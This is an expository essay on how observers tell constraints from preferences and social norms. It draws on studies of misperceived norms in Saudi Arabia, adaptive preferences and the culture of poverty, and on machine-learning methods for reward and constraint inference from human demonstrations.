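
The table gives invented answers from five villages where nobody eats fish. All figures are percentages of villagers except the second column, which is the average guess, and the third, which is the average rating of eating fish in the matching game.

| What keeps people from fish | Think it wrong | Guess of how many others think it wrong | Rating | Would eat it if it were free | Would eat it if it were free and accepted |
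|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They have no boats | 3 | 5% | 0.8 | 90 | 92 |
| They dislike it | 3 | 5% | 0.8 | 6 | 7 |
| A moral rule | 95 | 95% | −0.9 | 2 | 4 |
| A social norm that most support | 80 | 85% | −0.8 | 5 | 60 |
| A social norm that few support | 15 | 80% | −0.8 | 10 | 85 |

The matching game only separates the first two villages from the last three. People agree that eating fish is fine both in the village without boats and in the village where they dislike fish. The two-step method fills in the first two columns, so it also identifies the last village, where people are wrong about one another. Vignettes, or direct questions about changed circumstances, fill in the last two columns, which are the only ones that distinguish a constraint from a dislike, or a moral rule from a social norm.

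A low rating also doesn't show that the norm is the only thing stopping people. People in the last three villages may have no boats either. The last two columns are the least reliable, because people have to predict their own behaviour in a situation they may never have experienced.

### Women's work in Saudi Arabia

The last row of the table corresponds to a well-known case. In Saudi Arabia in 2017, fewer than 15 percent of women had jobs, and by custom a husband usually had the final word on whether his wife could take one. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) asked whether husbands knew what other husbands thought about wives working.

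Researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and brought them to a hotel in groups of about 30. Each group came from one part of the city, and the average man knew half of the others in the room. The men answered an anonymous survey on their phones, and 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. They then guessed how many of the others in the room had agreed, with a $20 prize for the closest guess. The average guess was 63 percent, and nearly three-quarters of the men guessed too low.

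Bursztyn and colleagues showed a random half of the men the true figure for their group. All the men then chose between a $5 gift card and signing their wives up for a service that matches women with jobs. Among men who had not seen the figure, 23 percent signed up their wives, compared with 32 percent of those who had. The increase came from men who had guessed too low.

Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the men and reached about three-quarters of them.

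| Wife, according to her husband | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a job outside the home | 6% | 16% |
| Had an interview for one | 1% | 6% |
| Works outside the home | 7% | 9% |

Chance could easily explain the last difference, though not the first two. The men who had seen the figure still believed that more of their neighbours supported women working.

The men might have said what they thought foreign researchers wanted to hear. Bursztyn and colleagues tested this in a national survey of about 1,500 married men. Some saw three statements about the labour market and reported only how many they agreed with. Others saw the same three plus the one about women's work. If the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.7, the difference of 0.8 means that 80 percent support the added statement, though nobody has revealed his own view of it. This method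 put support at 80 percent, compared with 82 percent when men were asked directly.

In another experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either telephoning from home or interviewing people in shopping malls for 20 percent more pay. About a third of the women who heard that 82 percent of young married men supported women's work chose the malls, compared with 18 percent of the others.

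The mistaken belief was holding some women back, but it was not the only obstacle, and perhaps not the largest. Two-thirds of the men who had seen the true figure still took the gift card. A man can also agree that women should be allowed to work without wanting his own wife to work. The main experiment didn't measure what the wives wanted, and women were still forbidden to drive at the time.

### When people are wrong about the norm

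An observer who asked these men only about other men would have found a norm. The men believed many others disapproved, they acted on that belief, and hardly any of their wives worked outside the home. This is pluralistic ignorance, and here a false belief about others sustains a real norm.

Görges and Nosenzo point out that an observer who asked the men only for their own opinions would have found a norm in *favour* of women's work. She would then have had to explain why so few women worked, and would probably have blamed a constraint, such as a shortage of suitable jobs. She would have been partly right to blame a constraint, because the men lacked a piece of information, and some of them acted differently once they had it. In that respect, their mistaken belief was like not knowing that the fish in a lake are safe.

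A mistaken belief of this kind therefore works as a norm, but one can remove it much as one would an informational constraint. In the last village in the table, boats alone would achieve little, because each family would still fear the others. Protecting the taboo out of respect would also be wrong, because few villagers are committed to it. The newcomer could instead tell everyone what the survey found, but she would first need to be confident in the 15 percent figure. If the villagers had hidden their real opinions, the first family to rely on her announcement would suffer for her mistake.

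### Sour grapes

All of these methods assume that people's answers reveal something other than their circumstances, but that can be false even when everyone is honest. Many surveys ask whether a young child suffers when its mother works, and researchers often treat agreement as a sign of a traditional norm. Görges and Nosenzo note that agreement could also reflect a lack of good childcare. East Germany built a dense network of nurseries under socialism and West Germany didn't, so a West German mother who says that children suffer may be accurately describing how her own child would fare if she worked.

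The philosopher Jon Elster described a deeper version of the problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster calls this *adaptive preference formation*. People stop wanting what they cannot have, without noticing, because that is more comfortable than wanting it in vain. He distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics recommended, and from learning by experience that one doesn't like something.

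A villager with no boat may therefore say, sincerely, that fish is disgusting and that she wouldn't eat it even if it were free. Her answers would belong in the second row of the table, though her lack of a boat caused them. If she also decided that only low people eat fish, she would seem to be reporting a norm.

Elster suggests two ways to recognise such cases. The first is to check whether the person has a choice. If she is free to eat fish and free not to, he argues, then necessity cannot be shaping her wish. The second is to check whether the preference reverses. Suppose a man prefers the country while he lives there, comes to prefer the city after moving to it, and prefers the country again after moving back. He is probably adapting to wherever he lives. If he still prefers the city after moving back, he has more likely learned something. Both tests need the person's options to change,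 so an interviewer can't apply them by asking more questions in the same interview. The first test may also miss some cases, because a distaste that began as sour grapes could outlast the shortage that caused it.

The economist Amartya Sen used the same idea to argue against measuring people's welfare by how satisfied they say they are. One of his examples is a health survey done in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 percent of the widows, though widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal. Sen thought the widows had learned to expect very little.

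Sen's alternative was to look at what people are able to do and be, which he called their *capabilities*. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but only the person fasting could have eaten more. For Sen, that difference in their options matters in itself.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum took this further in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She describes women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but who had not thought of their situation as wrong until a government programme encouraged them to discuss it. Nussbaum concludes that a society should secure a list of basic capabilities for everyone, including health, education and control over one's surroundings, whether or not people ask for them. She would not force anyone to use these capabilities, so a woman who could eat well may still choose to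 fast.

This offers some protection against mistaking resignation for a value, but it also gives outsiders a convenient reason to ignore answers they don't like. If poverty distorts what people want, an adviser can always dismiss a poor woman's disagreement by saying that she has adapted her wants to her poverty.

Serene Khader argues against this in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She reserves the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that are inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in bad conditions, and that the person would probably not have formed in better ones. Poverty alone doesn't make a preference adaptive. Having one such preference also doesn't show that someone can't think for herself, since people often give up one good to protect another. A woman who gives the best food to her husband may know that she needs it too. If she does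 this because she depends on his goodwill for her home and safety, her problem isn't a lack of self-respect, so persuading her that she deserves more food won't help much.

Khader advises treating a suspected adaptive preference as a reason to talk longer with the person, who usually knows more about her own trade-offs than the adviser does. The villagers who call fish disgusting would give no reason to suspect an adaptive preference if millet and goat keep them healthy. In a famine they would, but the newcomer should still ask what they think they would lose by eating fish.

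### A culture of poverty

People sometimes stop wanting what they cannot have, and this leads an observer to mistake a constraint for a preference. In the dispute over the "culture of poverty", critics accused social scientists of mistaking hardship for a whole system of values.

The anthropologist Oscar Lewis introduced the phrase "culture of poverty" in 1959, after studying poor families in Mexico. He argued that some of the very poor, in societies that exclude them, develop a way of life that includes little planning for the future, a sense of helplessness, and informal unions in place of marriage. Lewis thought this way of life began as a reasonable response to having few prospects. But he believed parents passed it on, so that by six or seven, children in slums had absorbed attitudes that would stop them from using better opportunities later. Others took this second claim to mean that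 money and jobs would do little for the poor until their values changed.

Lewis's own account of marriage doesn't fit that conclusion very well. He reported that many poor people considered legal marriage the ideal, though few of them married. A man without steady work or property had little to gain from the expense of marrying, and a woman might not want to tie herself to a man who could not support her.

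Elliot Liebow's *Tally's Corner* (1967) gives an example of the mistake. A white man drives a truck down a Washington street on a weekday morning, offering a day's work to the poor Black men he passes. One after another turns him down, and he concludes that they don't want to work. Liebow had spent more than a year with the men in the early 1960s and knew why they refused. Most of them had jobs, but some worked at night, some had the day off because they worked at weekends, and others were too ill or injured for heavy labour. He also argued that when such men spent money as if only the present mattered, they did so because they expected a future of badly paid work that led nowhere, not because they didn't value the future.

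The sociologist Hyman Rodman, who had done fieldwork in Trinidad, argued in *The Lower-Class Value Stretch* (1963) that poor people keep the values of the wider society but stretch them to include something more attainable. His position fell between those of sociologists who held that all classes share the same values and those who held that the poor have their own. For example, a couple may think marriage is best but that living together unmarried is also perfectly decent. They can then respect themselves and their neighbours without meeting a standard they can't afford. Rodman thought that people with stretched values are less strongly committed to any one of them.

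Researchers can easily miss this in a survey. If they ask poor couples only whether marriage is the ideal, the couples will say yes and seem to share everyone's values. If they ask only whether living together is acceptable, the couples will also say yes and seem to have values of their own. To detect a stretch, researchers need to ask about the whole range, from what people hope for to the least they would accept. The newcomer might find that villagers without boats think fish is the best food and millet is a respectable dinner, and she would be wrong to conclude from their pride in millet that they reject fish.

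Kathryn Edin and Maria Kefalas asked such questions for *Promises I Can Keep* (2005), in long interviews with 162 low-income single mothers in and around Philadelphia. The mothers said they valued marriage highly, though many commentators had assumed that poor women no longer did because so many had children without marrying. They wanted to marry a man they could trust, once they both had decent jobs, some savings and perhaps a house. Many thought that marrying sooner would probably end in divorce, which they considered worse than having a child while single.

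These interviews are strong evidence against the view that the mothers rejected marriage, but they don't show that money was the only obstacle. The mothers believed that people should not marry until they are ready, and this belief kept many of them single. Wealthier women could hold the same belief and still marry, because they could meet the standard. Unlike many middle-class women, the mothers didn't think they should put off having children until they were ready to marry. Both poverty and values shaped their lives, but an observer who looked only at marriage rates would have wrongly concluded that they placed little value on marriage.

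### Testing the answers

People's answers can reflect their circumstances, so one remedy is to ask what they would do in different ones. This works best when the question describes a specific change, such as a free boat or a nursery on the same street, and when people know someone who has experienced it. It doesn't help much when people have talked themselves out of wanting what they can't have, because a woman who has done this with fish will also say that she wouldn't eat it if it were free. People can also wrongly predict that they would act differently if one obstacle were removed, because they overlook others.

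A better check is to remove the obstacle for some people and see whether they do what they said. Abou Daher, Field and colleagues (2025), in *Drivers of Change*, did this in Riyadh after Saudi Arabia let women drive in 2018. The required driving course cost $800, half the average woman's monthly salary, and had a long waiting list. The researchers recruited 606 mostly poor women who said they were interested in driving, and offered 375 of them, chosen at random, the course and transport for free.

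About two years later, 81 percent of the women with a free place had started the course, compared with 19 percent of the others, and 53 percent had a licence, compared with 10 percent. Most had meant what they said, and cost and scarcity had been real obstacles. But nearly half still had no licence, and some women told the researchers that they could not get away from their families at the fixed times, that male relatives had refused permission, or that they doubted they could learn.

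The free places also raised the share of women with jobs from 21 to about 30 percent. All of this gain was among women who were widowed or had never married. More married and divorced women stopped looking for a job, and they had less freedom to spend money without permission. Abou Daher and colleagues think husbands and former husbands were reacting against the women's new independence. An early summary of *Drivers of Change* describes men's resistance to their wives' employment as a binding constraint on women's work. A survey that asked only about "the household" would not distinguish the husband's norm from the wife's constraint.

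Without an experiment, researchers can look for places where an obstacle is already small. *Understanding Cultural Constraints to Female Labor Force* (2021) studies Qatar because families there can easily get childcare and domestic help, so a lack of either is less likely to explain why women stay at home. This approach can't rule out obstacles that researchers haven't considered.

Melissa Kearney and Riley Wilson made a comparison of this kind that bears on the mothers in Philadelphia. If poor women were waiting for men with decent jobs, marriage should become more common where such jobs appear. In a 2018 study, they looked at parts of the United States where the fracking boom had raised the pay of men without a degree. Women there had more babies, both inside and outside marriage, but marriage did not become more common. Marriage did increase, however, when a coal boom raised men's pay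 in Appalachia in the 1970s and 1980s.

One explanation is that norms changed between the two booms. When having children outside marriage was shameful, a couple with a new income married first, but by the 2000s they no longer felt they had to. Another explanation is that fracking jobs could disappear quickly, so a few good years might not have given women the security that the mothers Edin and Kefalas interviewed said they were waiting for. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to know what couples in the fracking towns thought of marriage and what they believed their neighbours thought. Pay and marriage records don't contain that information.

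## How do systems that learn from one person's choices go wrong?

A system that learns from a log of someone's actions usually has only the log and can't interview the person, so its programmer has to supply what is missing. In *reward inference*, the programmer lists the options the person had, and the system infers what she wanted. In *constraint inference*, the programmer specifies what she wanted, and the system infers which options were closed to her. Both methods explain her behaviour by whatever the system has to infer, so reward inference tends to mistake limits on her options for preferences, and constraint inference tends to make the opposite mistake.

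### A wrong list of options

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who wants peanuts. The shop sells an expensive pack with flashy packaging and a cheap pack with dull packaging and more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes he saw both will infer that he likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

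The robot starts with several candidate rewards and revises its confidence in each one when it sees a choice:

P(θ | *c*, *C*) ∝ P(θ) × exp(β *r*(*c*; θ)) / Σ exp(β *r*(*c′*; θ))

The fraction is the familiar choice formula. θ is a candidate reward, P(θ) is the robot's confidence in it before seeing the choice, *c* is what the person chose, and *C* is the set of options the robot assumes she had.

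Suppose a robot watches the villager who has no boat. With the same values as before, it starts with even odds that she likes fish (worth 2 to her) or dislikes it (worth −4). If *C* contains fish and millet, each meal of millet multiplies the odds in favour of dislike by about 3.7. After ten meals the odds are about 470,000 to 1, because the robot has taken her lack of a boat as evidence that she dislikes fish. If *C* contains only millet, the fraction equals 1 for both candidates, and the odds stay even however long the robot watches.

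Freedman and colleagues sort such errors into classes. They consider only errors that stay hidden, because if the person does something that is not on the robot's list, the robot can detect the error at once and fall back on some safe behaviour. Each class name has a letter and a number. The letter is A if the best option across both lists was open to the person, and B if it appeared only on the robot's list. The number depends on how the two lists overlap.

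| Class | Was the best option open to her? | The robot's list | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Leaves out some of her options | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Has all her options and some she lacks | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Leaves some out and adds others | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Has all her options and some she lacks | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Leaves some out and adds others | 2.059 |

There is no B1, because a list that only leaves things out can't contain an option she lacks.

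The figures come from simulations on four grids of 20 by 20 squares, some of which contain lava. A simulated person walks from one corner towards a goal in the opposite corner. Her reward depends on the lava she crosses, whether she reaches the goal, and how long she takes. She demonstrates the best route on her own list of routes. The robot uses its list to infer her reward from that demonstration, then plans its own route. Freedman and colleagues ran 24 trials for each class with randomly chosen lists. Regret is the reward, by the person's own standard, that the robot loses by using the wrong list instead of the right one. It can be negative because a wrong list sometimes, by chance, brings the robot's inference closer to her true reward.

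The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong list often did no harm. The high average for B3 comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. To see why B3 is dangerous, suppose the villager likes tasty food but can get only millet and some bitter wild roots, so she eats the millet. If the robot's list has fish, millet and roots, which is class B2, it wrongly infers that she prefers millet to fish but correctly infers that she prefers millet to roots. If the list has fish and millet but no roots, which is class B3, she seems to choose the less tasty food, and the robot wrongly infers that she prefers bland food. Something similar happened on the grids, where one simulated person had only two routes, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. Every other route on the robot's list was shorter and had less lava than hers, so the robot inferred that she wanted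 long walks through lava.

Freedman and colleagues note that a complete reversal of this kind can't happen in B2 as long as the person has at least two options. The villager who can get only millet belongs to B2 but has just one option, and she too is taking the worst thing on the robot's list. People under the tightest constraints are the most likely to have a single option. In the grid trials, lists that were too long usually left the robot less confident than it should have been, but in her case a long list makes it almost certain of something false.

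The missing option can also be one the person never thought of. In a fifth grid, one route avoids the lava but does not end at the goal. People often take "goal" to mean the place where one stops, so the simulated person considers only routes that end there. She therefore demonstrates a long walk through lava, and the robot treats the lava-free route as one she considered and rejected. The regret was 0.666, nearly three times the average for B2.

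Some of these errors cancel out. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero under two conditions. First, any pair of lists must be just as likely to occur with the person's and the robot's lists swapped. Second, the person must choose the same thing from either list. Swapping the lists then turns any loss into a gain of the same size, which is why A1 and A2 have regrets of 0.04 and −0.04. But the second condition fails whenever a constraint has changed what someone does. A villager who eats millet because she has no boat would have chosen fish from the longer list, so the proof doesn't apply to her.

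Freedman and colleagues suggest that assuming too many options may be safer than assuming too few, because it makes the harmless class A2 more likely and B3 less likely. That seems right if the main worry is B3. But when a person's best option is out of her reach, the mistake is a list that is too long, and adding more options can at best move her from B3 to B2. Their other suggestion, that the robot could check its list with the person, would help her more.

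### When the person has a simpler map

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a woman called Alice who wants coffee and much prefers a small bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she could reach by cutting through an unlocked building, but she thinks the building is locked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who knows the building is unlocked and assumes that she does too will conclude that she prefers fast food. A programmer who doesn't know what a person overlooked can let the system infer that along with the person's preferences.

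Psychologists call a person's simplified picture of a situation a *construal*. In *inverse construal*, the system infers the construal and the reward together:

P(*R*, *T̃* | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | *R*, *T̃*) × P(*R*, *T̃*)

Here ζ is the route Alice took, *R* is her reward, and *T̃* is her belief about where each action leads. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning holds *T̃* fixed at the true dynamics and varies only *R*.

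Rane and colleagues tested this in three mazes made of solid blocks, some of which had pale notches that people could walk through. One simulated walker preferred a pink goal to a yellow one but hadn't noticed the notches. In two mazes, the only way to the pink goal was through the notches, so she went to the yellow one. In the third, she could reach the pink goal without them, and she went there. A system that inferred only rewards counted the visits and assigned a high probability to her preferring yellow. The joint system correctly inferred her preference for pink. Of 100 people who watched the same routes, 70 percent got this case right, compared with 98 or 99 percent in three easier cases. The other 30 percent mistook her failure to notice the notches for a preference for yellow, although the instructions had warned them that some walkers might miss the notches.

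The joint system needed the third maze because, in the other two, a walker who had missed the notches would have ended up at the yellow goal whichever colour she preferred. Its programmers also had to specify what she might have overlooked. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real situations have countless features and that a list written by hand would not be enough. But the problem they describe is common. They point out, for example, that people who don't apply for financial support may not know they are eligible, so a system shouldn't take their not applying as a lack of interest.

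Inverse construal protects against mistaking a constraint for a norm, but it can make the opposite mistake. Alice may know that the building is open but think it wrong to use its lobby as a short cut. She would still walk to the restaurant. The system has no hypothesis about manners, so its closest explanation would be that she hasn't noticed the door. Telling her about the door would do no harm, but a robot that went through the lobby to fetch her coffee would break a rule she follows.

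### Newer ways to learn rewards

In much recent work, the programmer still supplies the list of options. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same general model as Freedman and colleagues and treats each demonstrated step as a choice among all the actions in the model. According to *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), reward learning typically assumes that the human teacher is optimal apart from random noise, although some methods now flag behaviour that none of the system's hypotheses can explain. This would not help with the villager, because a dislike of fish explains her behaviour well.

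Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the assumption that anyone behaves optimally, and give limited skill and limited resources as two reasons why people might not. For each person, the programmer declares a number ε, the most that her behaviour could fall short of the best possible. The system then keeps every reward consistent with the declared numbers, rather than picking one. Suppose fish is really worth 1 more than millet to the villager. (The paper puts rewards on a different scale, but the logic is the same.) An ε of 0.5 would rule out her true reward, while an ε of 1 would keep it, along with every reward on which she prefers millet. Keeping all of these is more honest than giving a confident wrong answer. But to choose ε well, the programmer needs to know how far her circumstances make her fall short, which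 is a large part of what he wanted to find out.

A robot can also ask. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider someone who teaches a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. She keeps the cup upright and avoids collisions, but her path passes a laptop at varying distances. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have found it too hard to manage everything at once. In their model, the probability of a path is proportional to

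exp(Σ β*ᵢ* θ*ᵢ* φ*ᵢ*)

where φ*ᵢ* measures some feature of the path, such as distance from the laptop, θ*ᵢ* is how much she cares about that feature, and β*ᵢ* is how reliably her demonstrations reflect it. Because β*ᵢ* multiplies θ*ᵢ*, a value near zero for either one gives the same behaviour.

The robot looks for features that vary a lot from one demonstration to the next. It tells the person it is uncertain about, say, distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind. If her new paths keep clear of the laptop, she cared about that distance all along. In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations that followed such an explanation improved the robot's choice of paths by about 2 percent of the range from worst to best, while those given without one made it about 2 percent worse.

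The improvement is small. Merker and colleagues told every participant beforehand that the laptop mattered, and the robot always named the right feature. The result shows that people demonstrate better when they know what the robot is unsure about, but the study did not test whether the robot can recognise someone who is indifferent.

The method would also miss the case of the fish. It treats a feature that hardly varies as one the person has carefully controlled, and the amount of fish in the villager's meals never varies. So the robot would ask about her choice between goat and millet, which changes from day to day, but never ask why she eats no fish. Merker and colleagues do mention that a feature may stay constant because the person had no chance to vary it, but a test for high variation can't detect such cases.

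### Inferring what is off limits

In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) assume that the system already has a map of the environment and knows the person's goal. The system then searches for the forbidden states or actions that would best explain why she didn't take the expected routes.

Suppose a villager lives at *a* on this map and walks to a well at *c*, moving one square at a time up, down or sideways.

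| *g* | *h* | *i* |
|---|---|---|
| *d* | *e* | *f* |
| *a* | *b* | *c* |

Each step carries a penalty of 1, and β is 1. Eleven routes reach the well without entering any square twice. If nothing were in her way, the formula gives a 67 percent chance that she would take the direct route through *b* on any walk, and only a 9 percent chance that she would take the longer route through *d*, *e* and *f*. An observer watches her fetch water ten times, and she takes the longer route every time.

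The probability of her walks, if a set of squares *C* is forbidden, is

P(walks | *C*) = Π exp(*R*) / *Z*(*C*)*ᴺ*

where *R* is the reward of each walk, *N* is the number of walks, and *Z*(*C*) is the sum of exp(*R*) over all the routes that remain open. The numerator is fixed, because the observer has seen the walks and assumes that she knows the reward. The best explanation is therefore whatever makes *Z*(*C*) smallest without closing a route that the villager used. In other words, the algorithm forbids the square that people would be most likely to cross if they could.

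The villager never entered *b*, *g*, *h* or *i*. The algorithm picks *b* because forbidding it eliminates 87 percent of the walks that the map and goal predict, compared with 6 percent for *h* and 4 percent for *g* or *i*. With *b* forbidden, the probability of her usual route rises from 9 to 71 percent, which makes the ten walks together more than 900 million times as likely.

The algorithm then repeats the search with *b* closed. The best candidate is now *h*, and forbidding it too would raise the probability of her route from 71 to 100 percent. This would be a false alarm, because the villager has little reason to go through *h* on her way to the well. If the algorithm could keep adding constraints that help only slightly, it would tend to forbid whatever people had not done in the data. So Scobee and Sastry stop it when the fit improves by less than a threshold. In this example, their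 measure of misfit is minus the logarithm of the probability of her route. Forbidding *b* lowers it from 2.41 to 0.34, and forbidding *h* lowers it to 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the algorithm would stop after *b*, but with the threshold of 0.1 that they used in their own tests, it would forbid *h* too.

One of those tests used 100 simulated walks on a 9-by-9 grid. The algorithm found constraints that had affected the walks but missed a ban on moving diagonally backwards, which hardly any of the walks would have included anyway. It would also miss a village's ban on something that nobody there is tempted to do.

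Scobee and Sastry also tried the method on people. They first recorded people walking across an empty floor, to learn what they were trying to achieve, and then put an obstacle in the way. The algorithm correctly inferred from the walks of 16 volunteers that something was blocking the middle of the floor, but it marked only some of the squares the obstacle covered and also marked three that were clear.

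If the middle of the floor had been sacred ground, the volunteers would have walked around it in the same way, and the algorithm would have marked the same squares. The method identifies what people avoid, but not why. Recording people before and after a change helps to show when a limit appeared, but timing alone doesn't show whether people cannot cross a spot or will not, because a new hole in the ground and a new grave could both appear overnight.

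Scobee and Sastry define constraints as behaviours that are "infeasible or prohibited". In their example, a general model of driving might allow speeds of up to 500 kilometres an hour and accelerations of up to 12 metres per second squared. On a particular road, the law may limit the speed to 100 and the engine may limit the acceleration to 4. The algorithm treats these limits alike, which is reasonable if the purpose is to predict what the car will do. But someone who wants to help the driver needs to tell them apart, because he might welcome a more powerful engine but not a device that let him break the speed limit without getting caught.

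In the village, the newcomer has the same problem with square *b*. Laying a few planks across it would save the villager two steps on every trip if it is a ditch, but would be an insult if it is a burial ground. A robot that fetches water for her and can roll through ditches should cross *b* in the first case and go round it in the second.

The villager may also have no constraint and take the longer route because it is shady, or because a friend lives at *e*. The programmer assumed that she cared only about the number of steps, so the algorithm cannot represent either reason and instead infers that *b* is forbidden. If *b* were a ditch missing from its map, reward inference would make the opposite mistake and infer that she likes long walks.

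In *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021) adapted the same algorithm to continuous movement, partly in the hope of helping people with lower back pain. From recordings of how someone stands up, a clinician might infer which joint positions they avoid. But a patient may avoid a position because the joint won't reach it, because it hurts, or because a doctor once told her never to bend that way. These reasons call for different treatments, and the patient would have to explain which one applies.

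### Walls and penalties

Scobee and Sastry's method assumes that people never violate a constraint, so a single exception prevents it from inferring one. If the villager once ran across *b* with a sick child, the algorithm could no longer infer that *b* is forbidden, however many times she had gone round it. This makes the method poorly suited to learning norms, which people sometimes break.

Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, replace the walls with penalties, which they call *soft constraints*. Their example is a driver who normally obeys the speed limit but breaks it in an emergency. The system starts with the reward that the person would have without any constraints, and looks for the penalties that, once subtracted, make her behaviour most likely:

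*constrained reward* = *original reward* − *penalty*

Suppose the villager goes round *b* on ten walks and crosses it on the eleventh. The best-fitting penalty for crossing *b* is about 4.2, which makes it about as bad as walking four extra steps. The method can also attach penalties to general features, such as the colour of a square. In tests on new grids, a system that kept what it had learned about such features did better than one that started from scratch.

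To compare their method with older ones, Glazier and colleagues convert each penalty into a probability that the step is forbidden. They divide the penalty by σ, a measure of how much rewards vary in that environment, subtract 1, and apply a function that maps the result to between 0 and 1. A penalty of zero gives 27 percent, a penalty of σ gives 50 percent, and a penalty of 3σ gives 88 percent. The result measures how strongly people avoid something, so deep enough mud would get a high probability even though nobody has forbidden it.

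Walls do not always stand for what people can't do, or penalties for what they think they shouldn't. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) draws roughly that line, since an agent can violate a norm but not a physical constraint. This is correct as a definition, and a single crossing does prove that a square is passable. But a square that nobody has crossed may be either impassable or forbidden, and one that people cross occasionally may be muddy or may belong to a neighbour who dislikes trespassers. An unconditional moral rule also has the same effect on behaviour as a wall, because a villager who would never walk over a grave never shows that she could.

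Whether a system treats an option as closed or as carrying a penalty affects what it does in new situations. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two routes. One passes through a certain place and earns 10, while the other avoids it and earns 9. Experts always take the second route. One learner concludes that the place is closed, while another attaches a penalty of, say, 1.5 to it. Both copy the experts perfectly. If the second route's reward then drops to 8, the first learner still avoids the place, but the second goes through it, because 10 − 1.5 is 8.5, which is more than 8.

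Which learner is right depends on why the experts avoided the place, which their behaviour doesn't reveal. If it was a burial ground that they would never cross, the second learner has treated a moral commitment as something that enough benefit could outweigh, and has violated it. If it was just muddy, the first learner will keep taking the long way round when a sensible person would walk through the mud.

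### What constraint inference still takes for granted

These methods are collectively called *inverse constrained reinforcement learning*. Liu and colleagues describe the usual procedure as a loop. The system finds the best route under the constraints it has inferred so far, compares it with the expert's, and forbids the places that only its own route visits. It repeats this until the routes match.

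Liu and colleagues write that the field makes the identification problem manageable by assuming the system can observe the rewards, so it only has to find the constraints. Even then, different sets of constraints can explain the expert's behavior equally well, and researchers usually prefer the smallest. Some methods try to learn both rewards and constraints, but they need another way to choose between equally good explanations.

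The field's vocabulary also blurs the distinction between what people cannot do and what they will not do. For large problems, researchers train a neural network to estimate a "feasibility function", which gives a number between 0 and 1 for each action in each situation. Liu and colleagues describe this number in one place as the probability that the action is feasible and in another as the probability that it is safe, but some actions are feasible and unsafe, such as driving the wrong way down a motorway. The difference hardly matters to an engineer who wants a car never to do this, and most of the applications are of this sort.

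More recent work has kept these assumptions while making other improvements. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) still defines its task as recovering a constraint from an expert who maximises a known reward. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) starts from demonstrations that are each close to the best of the routes similar to it. It aims to learn complicated constraints from fewer demonstrations, and tests this on simulated quadcopters and a real robot arm.

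In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study a problem closer to that of the missing boat. They point out that a robot may not take an action because it can't or because it doesn't need to. They simulated pairs of robots carrying an object together, where one robot has a hidden fault, such as a joint that turns too slowly. A third robot watches the pair, then has to replace the healthy one on a new task.

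The main idea is to watch the healthy partner as well. If one robot can't turn a joint far enough, the other has to move differently to keep the object on course, and this compensation is evidence of the fault. In the hardest of three settings, the system's error in identifying the fault fell from 0.190 after one demonstration to 0.009 after eight. The third robot then succeeded on 63 percent of the new tasks, compared with 70 percent when the researchers gave it the true limits and 26 percent when it had no information about them.

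The system chooses from a list of possible physical faults, so if the slow robot were holding back because of a rule, the method would still report a faulty joint. None of these newer methods labels the source of a constraint. Merker and colleagues go furthest toward identifying a source, by asking the person, but their question distinguishes inattention from indifference and does not concern norms.

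Still, Ye and colleagues' idea of watching the partner suggests that a label could come from other people's reactions. People tend to pass things to someone who can't reach a shelf, but they tend to object when someone reaches for a thing she isn't supposed to touch. *NormGym* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can learn unfamiliar rules, draws the same distinction by defining norms by sanctions that others can see rather than by physical limits. A log of one villager's walks to the well records neither reaction, because it leaves out everyone else.

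## How do people infer a group's norms, and can this be programmed?

People who arrive somewhere new often work out the local rules without anyone explaining them, by watching what many others do, who helps whom and who scolds whom. Psychologists have studied how people do this and where they go wrong, and computer scientists have tried to write programs that infer these rules too.

### Unable or unwilling

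Babies begin to tell "cannot" from "will not" before they can talk. Behne, Carpenter and colleagues (2005), in *Unwilling versus unable*, studied how infants reacted when a woman who had been handing them toys failed to hand one over. Sometimes she was unwilling, and teased the child with the toy or played with it herself, and sometimes she was unable, for instance because she dropped it by accident. Infants of 9, 12 and 18 months showed more impatience, by reaching or looking away, when she was unwilling. Behne and colleagues found no such difference at six months.

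The infants went without the toy in both cases, so they were responding to more than the outcome. But the experiment doesn't distinguish between reasons for being unwilling. A woman who wanted the toy for herself and a woman who believed that babies shouldn't have toys would both count as unwilling.

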